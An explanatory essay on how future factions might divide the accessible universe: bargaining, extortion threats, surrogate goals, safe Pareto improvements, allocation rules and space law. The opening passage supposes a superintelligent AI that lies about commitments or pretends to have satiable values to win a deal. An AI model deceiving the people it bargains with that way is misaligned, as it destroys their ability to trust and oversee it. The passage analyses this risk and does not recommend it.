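People and an AI may both badly want a deal, for example if a reckless competitor is two months away from building a different AI that would destroy them both. But even if the first AI could bind itself, the people couldn't tell a real commitment from a lie or an honest mistake. The AI could offer them tools for inspecting its mind, but they couldn't check whether the tools were reliable.

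*If Anyone Builds It* compares this to buying a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. A buyer should pay only if the chance that it works is above 80%. But knowing that most cars on the lot work doesn't help if the dealer can see that the buyer can't tell which ones do, because he will then offer a broken one.

Parties that can read each other's reasoning can solve the problem. In a 2014 paper, MIRI researchers studied programs that could inspect each other's code before playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They designed one, FairBot, that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and they proved that any two FairBots cooperate. Two superintelligent AIs might make deals this way, but people can't yet read an AI's mind well enough to predict what it will do after it becomes far more intelligent.

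A satiable AI has much less reason to break a promise than a linear one. Suppose each has promised people half of the accessible universe. A linear AI would double its value by breaking the promise. A satiable AI that reaches half its maximum value with one star would gain only 10⁻²² of that maximum, so a very slight preference for honesty, or a very small chance that it is in a simulation and will be punished, would be enough to make it keep its promise. A linear AI therefore has a reason to pretend to be satiable, and people who can't verify its promises probably can't verify which kind of AI it is either.

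Weaker AI systems might keep their agreements, particularly if their developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts this but argues that a weak AI may be unable to bind the stronger AI it becomes, just as few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four.

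## A faction that threatens to produce what another view thinks bad

A faction can gain from another by offering something the other wants or by threatening to do something the other thinks is bad. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a great deal about how animals are treated and Alice doesn't care at all. Alice commits to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless.

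If this were a trade, Bob could turn it down and be no worse off than if he had never met Alice. Under her threat, he either loses resources or sees the animals suffer, so by his standards the world is worse than it would have been without her. A war over resources also does damage, but as a side effect of trying to win, whereas Alice targets the animals because Bob cares about them.

Alice could instead threaten to destroy something Bob values or to withhold something he wants. Forethought worries less about these threats because threatening to create something Bob thinks is bad usually gives Alice more leverage for the same resources. Suppose Bob thinks a galaxy of mistreated animals is 100 times as bad as a galaxy of happy animals is good. Alice would then have to destroy 100 galaxies of happy animals to do as much harm, in Bob's view, as creating one galaxy of mistreated animals.

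### Giving in and refusing

Suppose Bob's faction has linear values, holds 10% of the accessible universe (2 billion galaxies) and gives bads this hundredfold weight. Alice threatens to use two million galaxies to mistreat animals. To Bob, that is as bad as losing 200 million galaxies, so he would give her any smaller number to prevent it. If she demands slightly fewer than 200 million, he ends up with about 9% of his maximum value whether he agrees or she carries out the threat. But Alice gains almost 200 million galaxies if he agrees and wastes two million if he refuses.

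Extortion can ruin a linear faction even if nobody carries out a threat. Forethought adds that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and could then lose most of their resources to people who are more willing.

A satiable faction, by contrast, can be very vulnerable to such a threat. Suppose Bob's faction has a half-value point of one star and counts goods and bads on separate, symmetric curves, so that one star system of mistreated animals would take away half its maximum value. It would then do as well keeping one star with the animals safe as keeping all 2 billion of its galaxies with the animals mistreated. Alice could therefore demand almost everything it owns by threatening to misuse a single star.

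This faction would lose almost nothing by giving in, provided Alice left it a galaxy. Nearly all of its risk comes from threats that someone carries out, perhaps because the faction wrongly thought the threatener was bluffing, or because two threateners demanded the same galaxies.

### How much harm each view can absorb

The next table shows what happens to a faction with 10% of all resources as others spend more on carrying out threats against it. A unit of bads counts 100 times as much as a unit of goods for the linear faction and for the satiable faction that judges the net total of the two. The satiable faction with separate curves for goods and bads weights them equally. All figures are percentages of the faction's maximum value.

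| Resources spent on executed threats | Linear | Satiable, net total | Satiable, separate curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| One star | 10% | Almost 100% | 50% |
| 10 million galaxies (0.05%) | 5% | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |
| One star less than 20 million galaxies | Almost 0% | 99% | Almost 0% |
| 20 million galaxies (0.1%) | 0% | 0% | Almost 0% |

The linear faction loses value steadily and has none left once threats use up 0.1% of the universe. The faction that judges the net total loses almost no value from the first 20 million galaxies of bads, because its balance is still far more than it needs. Then one more star of bads lowers its value from 99% to zero, and another would lower it to −99% if its curve has the same shape below zero.

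If the faction with separate curves also gave bads a hundredfold weight, the first star system of bads would leave it with only 1% instead of 50%. So a faction with concave values can be content with a tiny share of resources and still lose nearly all its value to a small amount of bads. How vulnerable it is depends on how it counts bads, and we can't infer that from its attitude to a small share.

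Judging the net total is safer, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find one of its implications strange. A future with a million galaxies of goods and a million equally weighty galaxies of bads would be as good as extinction, but adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it mostly great.

They also doubt that there is any limit to how bad things can be. A faction with separate curves that is already close to its lower limit would accept any amount of further suffering in return for a small good. But without a lower limit, threats are even more dangerous. If each star system of bads subtracted half of the faction's maximum value, two would cancel the most good it could have, and 20 million galaxies of them would put its total below zero by five billion billion times that maximum.

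Threats also change how much a satiable faction should sell. If it judges the net total and weights bads a hundred times as heavily as goods, its 2 billion galaxies can offset 20 million galaxies of bads, but the Milky Way alone can offset only a hundredth of a galaxy. It should then keep more than the Milky Way, unless it also counts the happy lives that total utilitarians create elsewhere as goods.

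### Forethought's verdicts

If carrying out threats uses 1% of all resources in an otherwise perfect future, it lowers that future's value by at most two percentage points for someone who weights goods and bads equally. One point comes from the good those resources no longer produce, and the other from the bad they produce instead. For someone who weights bads a hundred times as heavily as goods, the same future is worse than extinction.

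Forethought gives the following verdicts on whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future, depending on which moral view is correct. The middle column assumes that executed threats use a small but meaningful fraction of resources.

| Correct view | With executed threats | With threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, net total, bads not much heavier than goods | Likely | Yes |
| Upper limit, net total, bads much heavier | Unlikely | Yes |
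| Upper limit, goods and bads counted separately | Unlikely, with a value of zero at most | Yes |
| Linear, bads not much heavier | Uncertain, and unlikely unless the view is unusually compatible with others | No |
| Linear, bads much heavier | Unlikely | No |

Preventing threats changes the verdict for two of the three kinds of view that put an upper limit on value, but it doesn't solve the linear views' problem of finding good trades. MacAskill warns that if threats are not prevented, the future could be worse than nothing.

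The first verdict assumes that there are enough goods to outweigh the bads. If a faction gets value only from its own 10% of the universe and others spend 1% on threats against it, the balance becomes negative once bads count more than ten times as much as goods. The "yes" for separate counting is also optimistic, because stopping threats would remove only one source of harm. On this view, one star system of suffering is just as bad if it results from an accident or if another faction simply wants it.

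### Refusing to give in

The most direct defence is to commit to never giving in to threats. A faction that is sure its threat will be refused has nothing to gain by making it, and would waste resources by carrying it out.

But refusal deters Alice only if it is close to certain. She gains almost 200 million galaxies if linear Bob gives in and loses two million if he doesn't, so her threat is worthwhile if he is even slightly more than 1% likely to give in. Against the faction with separate curves, she risks one star to gain 2 billion galaxies, so even a one-in-a-billion chance that it gives in would be more than enough.

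Alice may also have bound herself to carry out her threat, either because she committed first or because she doesn't believe his commitment to refuse. In that case, the harm both sides wanted to avoid happens. Baumann (2018), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, adds that threateners could punish anyone who commits to refusing, to discourage others from doing the same. Baumann thinks refusal may still prove valuable, but he would want another protection in place first.

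A faction that refuses threats must also recognise them, and Baumann thinks it is quite hard to distinguish threats from trades that benefit both sides. Alice might ask Bob to pay her to stop farming animals. This is extortion if she started in order to be paid, like the meat-eater in Ord's example, and a trade otherwise. Bob loses good trades if he refuses all such offers, but accepting the ones that look sincere gives Alice a reason to disguise her threats.

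### Surrogate goals

Baumann proposes that an agent adopt a surrogate goal, which is a new goal that threats will target instead of what the agent originally cared about. His example is preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Someone who would have threatened to kill the agent can now threaten to make the sphere. If the agent refuses to give in and the threatener carries out the threat, the result is a harmless sphere instead of a death.

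Surrogate goals don't stop extortion, because an agent must take threats against its surrogate goal as seriously as the original threats, and so will still sometimes give in. They offer little to a linear faction that always gives in, but a great deal to a satiable faction that could lose half its value if one star were used for cruelty. If the surrogate goal is to prevent platinum spheres and the threatener fills that star system with them instead, the faction loses practically nothing by its original values.

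The goal has to meet several conditions:

- It should not affect the agent's behaviour when nobody is making threats. A very rare object helps, as does a goal that becomes active only under threat, though the agent then needs a reliable way to detect threats.
- A threatener should not be able to attack both goals with one act, or gain by adding a threat against the original goal. Baumann suggests caring about the size of the sphere, so that a threatener who wants to raise the stakes makes a bigger one.
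- The threatener has to believe that the agent really has the goal. Once the agent has it, however, it has a reason to keep quiet about it.
- Threatening the agent should be about as attractive as before. If it becomes less attractive, threateners may punish the change, and if it becomes more attractive, there will be more extortion.

The last condition is especially hard to meet when threateners differ. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) models threateners who know better than their targets how much they would lose, for example in reputation, by carrying out each threat. Suppose some would lose less by carrying out cruelty than by making spheres, others would lose more, and the target can't tell which are which. If the target cares equally about both, the first group will still threaten cruelty. If it cares enough about spheres to make the first group threaten those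 instead, the second group will find extortion more profitable than before.

The choice is harder when there are many factions. If several people who care about the same animals adopt different surrogate goals, a threatener may prefer to threaten the animals, because that puts pressure on all of those people at once. But if people share a surrogate goal, a threat that would otherwise have affected only one of them can affect the others too. Baumann thinks surrogate goals should overlap as much as the original goals do, but he sees no obvious way for everyone to agree on which surrogates to pair with which original goals.

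It is also hard for people to start caring about platinum spheres at will. Baumann tentatively compares surrogate goals to anger at the burning of a flag, which may stand in for harm to the country itself, but he thinks they are more realistic for AI systems. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested surrogate goals in language models. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens to spend money on harming the model's user, and paired each with an equally expensive threat to burn the money. They wanted the model to give in equally often to both.

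Telling the model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Training it on suitable examples worked much better, and so did a three-step procedure. In that procedure, the model detects a threat to burn money, rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and then answers the rewritten version without seeing the original. The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, it changed the model's behaviour by about 1–5%, compared with about 9% after training.

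The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all now several generations old, and GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats. The experiment shows that a model can respond to a substitute threat as it would to the original, but not that a threatener would believe this and choose the substitute. Oesterheld and colleagues note that if an agent treats both threats alike, a threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless one. The agent could give in slightly less often to the harmful threat, but that might backfire if the threatener had not noticed the surrogate goal.

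### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the rules of an interaction that leaves every party at least as well off as it would have been, however the interaction would have gone, so the parties don't need to agree on who would have won.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) illustrate this with a version of Chicken, a game in which each player can dare or swerve. A threatener committed to carrying out a threat and a target committed to refusing it are like two players who both dare. If each player expects the other to swerve, neither will accept an even compromise.

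In this version, the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 points and leaves her with nothing. She would never do this without an agreement, but the extra points make a better agreement possible. Both players first commit to real moves and transfers of points that depend on what they will write, and then each writes "dare" or "swerve" on paper. For example, if the first writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first gives her 3 points.

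| Choices | Original points | Points under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

Each new score is half the old one plus 2.5. This leaves the relative appeal of the choices unchanged, so the players should choose as they would have anyway. Neither player ever does worse, and both lose far less if both dare.

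The agreement appeals to factions because it makes the worst outcome milder, even if each is convinced that the other will back down. But it depends on both sides making binding commitments together before the game starts. It also preserves the original balance of power, so a target that would have given in without it still gives in.

The parties must also choose among possible improvements, and they can end up bargaining over that choice. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Letting players pay each other made improvements much more common but tended to make them harder to agree on, because payments can shift the gains from one player to the other.

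In ordinary Chicken, where nobody can concede, every outcome except two dares gives the players 6 points in total, and payments alone don't improve the result. The players can agree that whenever both write "dare", they will actually swerve and give the 24 points this saves to an outsider who has bought the right to them. Each then gets −9, as in the original game, plus half of what the outsider paid. Factions that own the whole accessible universe between them may have no outsider to sell to. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that two separate groups of players could exchange such rights instead, so two pairs of rival factions might insure each other.

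*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes another approach, which does not rewrite payoffs. The players act through computer programs that can renegotiate. If the original programs would have reached a wasteful outcome, such as a threat being refused and then carried out, the renegotiating programs replace it with something better for both players. This works only when both players use such programs.

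### Laws against threats

A law could aim to stop extortion altogether. Most legal systems already punish threats of violence and some forms of blackmail, and many treat a contract signed under duress differently from one signed freely. Forethought points out that these systems still don't rule out every value-destroying threat, which suggests it may be very hard to draw the line objectively.

Enforcing a law that banned only harm done as leverage would require proof of a faction's motives. Alice could claim that she likes mistreating animals or, if she can edit her own values, come to like it before she approaches Bob. A law that banned everything any faction considers bad would be far too broad. It would forbid the total utilitarians' entire project, because some environmentalists think settling other galaxies would be a catastrophe. A ban on specific acts, such as torture, would be easier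 to enforce, but threateners could look for harms it didn't cover.

Forethought also doubts that all factions would agree to a reliable ban, or that the ban would last. A faction that cares about little beyond its own galaxies is hard to threaten, so it would gain little protection from the ban and lose the chance to gain resources by threatening others. If it later became strong enough to ignore the ban, it would have a reason to do so.

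The factions at risk could offer the others galaxies in exchange for signing a law that bans such threats. If linear Bob expected threats to use 0.05% of the universe, he would give up to half of his 2 billion galaxies for an effective ban. The faction with separate curves would give up nearly all of its galaxies to prevent a single star system of suffering. But rewarding factions according to how much harm they could do is close to giving in to them, and would encourage others to acquire the same power before the law was signed. Forethought nevertheless concludes that preventing such threats is worth a serious effort, even if it requires considerable sacrifices, because most of the moral views it considers are so vulnerable to them.

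## Rules for settling space among many groups

Even if a law stopped all extortion, groups would still have to settle who gets which galaxies. Two groups can bargain over this. With many groups, the outcome depends heavily on the rule they use and on whether their values are linear or satiable.

Suppose 100 groups have claims on the accessible universe. Ninety are satiable, with a half-value point of one star, and the other ten have linear or square-root values. Each group cares only about its own galaxies, and nobody trades afterwards. They could use any of five rules:

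- One ruler: a lottery picks one group, which takes everything.
- Majority decision: a coalition of 51 groups divides everything equally among its members.
- Equal shares: each group gets 1%, or 200 million galaxies.
- Shares by power: one very strong group gets 50.5%, and the other 99 get 0.5% each.
- A reserve: each satiable group gets one galaxy, and the other ten groups divide the rest equally.

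The table shows what fraction of its maximum value a group can expect before anyone knows who will win the lottery, join the coalition or be strongest.

| Rule | Linear | Square root | Satiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Majority decision | 1% | 7% | 51% |
| Equal shares | 1% | 10% | Almost 100% |
| Shares by power | 1% | 8% | Almost 100% |
| A reserve | 10% | 32% | Almost 100% |

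The first four rules each allocate all the resources and give every group the same chances, so every group's expected share is 1%. A linear group cares only about this expected share, as it does when choosing between a split and a lottery, while a satiable group cares almost entirely about its chance of getting anything.

The reserve gives linear groups more because the ninety satiable groups take a total of 90 galaxies instead of 18 billion. If 50 of the 100 groups were linear, each linear group would get only 2%. Trade after an equal division could produce a similar result, but the linear groups would have to give something in return for the extra galaxies.

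To set up a reserve, the organisers have to find out which groups are satiable. A satiable group has almost no reason to lie, since one galaxy is more than enough for it. But a square-root group wrongly classed as satiable would get 0.0007% of its maximum, compared with 10% under equal shares, so equal shares are safer if nobody can tell the groups apart.

The one-ruler row assumes that the ruler keeps everything. A satiable ruler could set up the reserve instead and lose almost nothing, but only goodwill would lead it to do so. If every satiable ruler did this, a satiable group could expect about 90% of its maximum and a linear group about 10%.

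Forethought reports that surprisingly many readers of its drafts were optimistic even about a global dictator, because they expected the dictator to work out what is truly valuable and come to want it. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues in response that a dictator might learn what is valuable and not care. If moral beliefs change what people want, a dictator who likes her present aims has a reason to avoid learning the truth.

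### Why division makes middling futures likely

For a linear group, the future is either nearly perfect or nearly worthless under one ruler, but certain to be worth 1% of the maximum under equal shares. This difference matters in a debate about what people who care about the distant future should work on.

Nick Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Maxipok makes most sense if nearly all possible futures have either almost no value or a great deal. Forethought argues that futures don't divide this way, partly because groups may share out space roughly in proportion to their power when settlement begins. If only some of them put their galaxies to the best use, the value of the future could be anywhere between zero and the maximum.

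Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript b stands for wasting one's time or money, and x for taking some action. The expected gain from the action is then

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

The part before the plus sign is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the part after it is the gain from making the surviving future better. In Forethought's example, a strong world government would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century, but its authoritarian control would lower the value of the future by 5%. If the future without that government is worth 1, the lower risk adds 0.01 and the worse future subtracts 0.05, but following Maxipok would still mean choosing the government.

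The same formula applies to changes in a group's share of resources. Suppose the correct view is linear, its supporters will control 1% of resources, and there is a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Removing the remaining risk adds 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, to expected value. Raising the supporters' share from 1% to 1.1% adds 0.99 × 0.001, about ten times as much.

If the correct view is satiable, removing the risk adds about 0.01 and the larger share adds almost nothing, so Maxipok is good advice unless other groups make things that the correct view considers bad. Forethought points out that the future could then range from somewhat good to almost as bad as possible, depending on how much of these things the groups make.

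A group that works to increase its share of space can gain only what other groups lose. If all 100 groups put equal effort into this, their efforts cancel out, whereas preventing extinction helps all of them. There is a stronger case for pursuing changes that few would resist, such as persuading satiable groups to give up galaxies they barely want.

A shift in shares also has to last, and Forethought thinks it may, because a group that holds a star system could probably defend it against a much richer attacker. The attacker would have to hit targets from light years away, perhaps through dust the defender had put in the way, and the defender could threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. Advanced AI could also enforce a constitution indefinitely, since it can copy itself exactly and check later versions against stored originals. Even a brief advantage might therefore become permanent.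 In Forethought's example, a dictator who has secured power for ten years uses that time to secure another twenty, and gets advanced AI before those twenty years are over.

*Stratified Utopia* expresses less confidence that a division would last. A group whose values change may seize galaxies it once gave away if attacking turns out to be easier than defending, or if nobody can enforce old contracts.

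### What a majority can ban

A majority can greatly harm a minority without taking any of its territory, by voting on what people may do there. Votes count equally however strongly people feel, so a majority's mild objections can override a minority's desperate need.

Suppose each of the 100 groups has 1% of the universe. One linear group thinks the best use of its galaxies is to fill them with blissful digital minds. Sixty satiable groups find this distasteful, and a ban would raise each one's value by a ten-thousandth of its maximum. If the linear group's next-best use is a thousandth as good, the ban cuts its value from 1% of its maximum to 0.001%, even though it keeps all 200 million of its galaxies.

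The factor of a thousand comes from a hypothesis Forethought calls the extremity of the best, which says that the best uses of resources are, on average, over a thousand times as good as the other good uses that future people are likely to choose. Forethought is agnostic about whether this is true. If next-best uses are nearly as good as the best ones, bans do much less damage.

The linear group can't win the votes it needs by offering galaxies. Each satiable group is already within 10⁻²⁰ of its maximum, so gaining even the whole universe would matter far less to it than the ban. The linear group would have to offer something else, such as better protection. Satiable groups will trade away surplus galaxies for very little, but for the same reason it may be impossible to compensate them for something they dislike.

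Forethought adds that people may vote to show loyalty to their social group, and that a procedure for giving everyone what they want can produce very different results from one that pools people's best guesses about what is right. One way to protect minorities is to let each group make rules only for its own territory, with an exception for threats. This would not satisfy people who care about suffering wherever it happens, because a cruel group could still do as it liked within its own territory.

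### When few people hold power

A view can also get no share of resources because nobody in power holds it. Suppose one person in 1,000 holds a view, and the people in power are a random sample of the population. If 100 people are in power, there is a 90% chance that none of them hold the view. With 1,000 people the chance is 37%, and with 10,000 it is about 0.005%.

If one person in 1,000 holds a linear view and nobody trades, the view's expected share is one part in 1,000 however many people hold power. But if everyone else with power is satiable, even one supporter could trade for almost all the galaxies. The view's expected value is then about 10% of its maximum when 100 people hold power, and almost 100% when 10,000 do. So linear views also have a reason to want power spread widely, provided they can trade.

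Real leaders are not a random sample. Forethought recommends working to ensure that responsible, humble and morally motivated people design any institutions that may become permanent. It also recommends working to prevent any single country or company from dominating the institutions that govern advanced AI.

### Shells around the Earth

*Stratified Utopia* proposes dividing space by distance. People's ordinary wishes would shape the Earth and nearby space, and their linear and very patient values would shape the distant galaxies. The result would be a series of shells. The innermost is today's world without factory farming or extreme poverty. Further out are people who live for centuries, then people with mechanical bodies, then people in simulated worlds. The outermost shell may contain nobody, only matter arranged to maximise whatever people would value after ideal reflection.

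The essay suggests that markets, negotiation, war or a ruler with mixed values could all lead to this arrangement, because each tends to give resources to whoever cares about them most. In a war, for example, each side would exhaust itself defending what it most wanted. One online critic thought the winner of a war would more likely take everything. The essay puts the chance of something like a stratified utopia at only about 5%, the product of a 75% chance that resources go to those who value them most, a 50% chance that ordinary and linear values have similar influence, a 45% chance that they still want different resources at the time, and a 30% chance that the division lasts.

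In the essay's version of a fair split, ordinary values get 1% of the cosmos, which is enough to achieve 99% of what they could with all of it. Linear values get the rest of the cosmos. On the satiable curve, these figures imply that ordinary values reach half their maximum value at about two million galaxies, far above the one star of common-sense utopia.

A larger half-value point matters if there are aliens. The essay cites a model in which expanding alien civilisations leave humanity with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. One per cent of the lower figure is 1,000 galaxies, which is ample for someone who needs a few stars. Someone with a half-value point of two million galaxies would get about 0.05% of her maximum value from them.

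Critics of the essay objected that some people's utopias are bad by the standards of others, such as people who see nature as full of suffering. The author replied that people with this view of nature usually care about scale, so distant galaxies matter far more to them than Earth does. But he had no good answer for someone whose only wish is that no suffering exists on Earth. Fulfilling that wish takes hardly any resources, but it conflicts with the wishes of anyone who wants wild animals to remain. Extra galaxies don't help with this conflict or with another the author mentioned, over Jerusalem's Temple Mount, where some people would mourn if a new Jewish temple were never built and others would mourn if al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it.

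The design also includes firewalls that stop information from passing inwards, partly so that each inner society keeps its character. By most measures of welfare, people in the inner shells would have worse lives than those further out, and they wouldn't know it. The essay suggests moving people outwards when they die, if on reflection they would want to go. This helps the people who move, but people who don't know about the outer shells can't choose to leave earlier or judge whether the division is fair.

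### What everyone should get

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, do not design a particular future. They look for considerations that should count for more than they do today if superintelligent AI is on its way, whatever a person's politics. Four of them concern who gets what:

- Everyone alive would share the risk. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI could die because of it, so fairness requires that she also get some of the benefits.
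- AI could concentrate wealth and power, or reshuffle them unpredictably. People who dislike either prospect, or expect to lose by it, have a reason to favour continuity.
- Nobody knows who will build such an AI. Most people are averse to risk, so most would gain from an agreement, made in advance, to share the proceeds.
- Growth would make generosity cheap. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it would pay everyone $40,000 a year.

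Bostrom and colleagues think the point about risk also applies to power. In their view, most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. This counts strongly against the one-ruler rule.

Continuity favours dividing space according to power, while the other three considerations favour a guaranteed minimum for everyone. Setting aside a small reserve for everyone and dividing the rest according to power would partly satisfy all four. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that for an extremely rich state it may hardly matter whether it gives away 0.1% or 10%, as long as it gives something. A reserve of 0.1% of the accessible universe would provide ten billion people with a billion stars each. Bostrom and colleagues use a lower estimate of reachable stars, between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰, but even 10¹⁸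 would give each person 100,000 stars from the same reserve.

This reasoning relies on most people having concave values. Someone with linear values gains nothing from insurance itself, and would see a billion stars as one ten-trillionth of what she wants. If wealth makes people's preferences linear, as Forethought fears, that is another reason to agree on the minimum early.

### If variety is valuable in itself

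Dividing space among many groups would also lead to many ways of life. On most theories, this variety is valuable only if it helps people live better. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill from joint work with Christian Tarsney, argues that it also matters for its own sake.

The draft compares a world of very different people, all with very good lives, with a world of equally many exact copies of the best-off person in the first. Many people prefer the varied world, but two common principles imply that the world of copies is better. The Pareto principle says that a change is an improvement if it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. Raising everyone in the varied world to the best-off person's level of welfare would therefore improve it. The anonymity principle says that two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level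 of welfare. The improved world is therefore exactly as good as the world of copies, so the world of copies is better than the original.

MacAskill's alternative starts by imagining all possible types of experience laid out like a map, with similar types close together. Each good experience adds to the intensity at its own point and very near it. How much an area contributes to the value of the world depends on a concave function of its intensity, with an upper limit. If I⁺(t) and I⁻(t) are the intensities of good and bad experiences at type t, the value of a world is

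V = ∫ f(I⁺(t)) dt − ∫ f(I⁻(t)) dt.

The first few copies of an experience add almost as much value as the original, but after a great many, further copies add very little.

How much this favours dividing space depends on how quickly the value of each kind of good life levels off as it gets more resources. Suppose there are 100 equally important kinds, and the value of each follows the satiable curve. One ruler could fill the universe with a single kind, or 100 groups could divide it and each create a different kind. If each kind reaches half its maximum value with the resources of one star, the uniform future has 1% of the value of the varied one. If reaching half takes the resources of the whole accessible universe, the uniform future has about half the value of the varied one, and if it takes 100 times as much, 99%.

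Supporters of the saturation view may still value resources almost linearly. If the range of possible lives is vast compared with what the available galaxies can hold, they can always use another galaxy for new kinds of lives. Unlike total utilitarians, they could value a neighbour's galaxy of slightly less happy but very different lives more than another copy of their own.

In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill infers that only a narrow range of futures is near-best. A future of joyful and highly varied human lives could still miss most of the possible value if it had no AI or alien-like forms of life. He also suggests that variety could be a moral public good. If everyone pursued the best life for themselves and chose the same one, people who value variety would all prefer an agreement to live differently.

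The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that replacing the copies with varied people makes particular lives worse and nobody's life better. MacAskill answers that the principle behind this objection would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or nature beyond what they do for people's welfare. He adds that few of us would choose to repeat our single best moment forever, even if we never got bored. That comparison is persuasive only if a world of many people is relevantly like one long life, and someone who objects on behalf of particular people will deny that it is.

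Bad experiences are a harder problem, as MacAskill accepts. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* points out that if repeated suffering counts only up to a limit, a trillion tortured lives could be no worse than a billion. Without a limit, tiny chances of immense suffering would dominate every decision.

The institute's main objection is that MacAskill misunderstands why variety matters. The institute follows John Stuart Mill, who thought that people need "experiments in living" to discover which lives are worth living, and that nobody can work this out beforehand. On this account, a theorist who draws a map of all valuable experiences assumes knowledge that future people have yet to gain. In his draft, MacAskill says that readers should, for now, treat the map as a mathematical device for getting the desired results.

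This objection applies even more strongly to a fixed plan of shells that assigns each way of life a place. But MacAskill and Cosmos Institute both have reason to want many groups with their own territory. They would disagree if the experiments ended and everyone settled on the same life. MacAskill would still see a loss, whereas Cosmos Institute has less reason to object, as long as people chose freely and could change their minds.

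### What the law says

Current law adopts none of the five rules. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate outer space or any celestial body by any means, including claims of sovereignty, use, or occupation. The treaty therefore bars countries from claiming a galaxy, but it gives no method for deciding who may use one. It is also ambiguous about whether people can own materials they remove, and since 2015 American law has let US citizens own what they extract from asteroids. A country can leave the treaty with a year's notice.

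Forethought suggests an explicit temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources in space, to prevent a premature division. By Ord's figures, a delay of a century would put about 300 galaxies out of reach. A group with 1% of the universe would lose three of its 200 million galaxies, and a satiable group would hardly notice. Cheating is a much bigger danger than delay. If star systems are easy to defend, a group that breaks the ban could keep whatever it reaches first, so the others would need to detect and stop its launches while its ships were still close to home.

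Forethought also proposes that major treaties on space resources should lapse unless the parties renew them. This would let people correct mistakes, but a group that expected to grow stronger could wait for the treaty to expire and then demand more. Satiable groups would have the most to fear, because they could lose nearly everything if a new treaty left them out. The original treaty could protect them by making a small reserve permanent and letting only the rules for the other galaxies expire.
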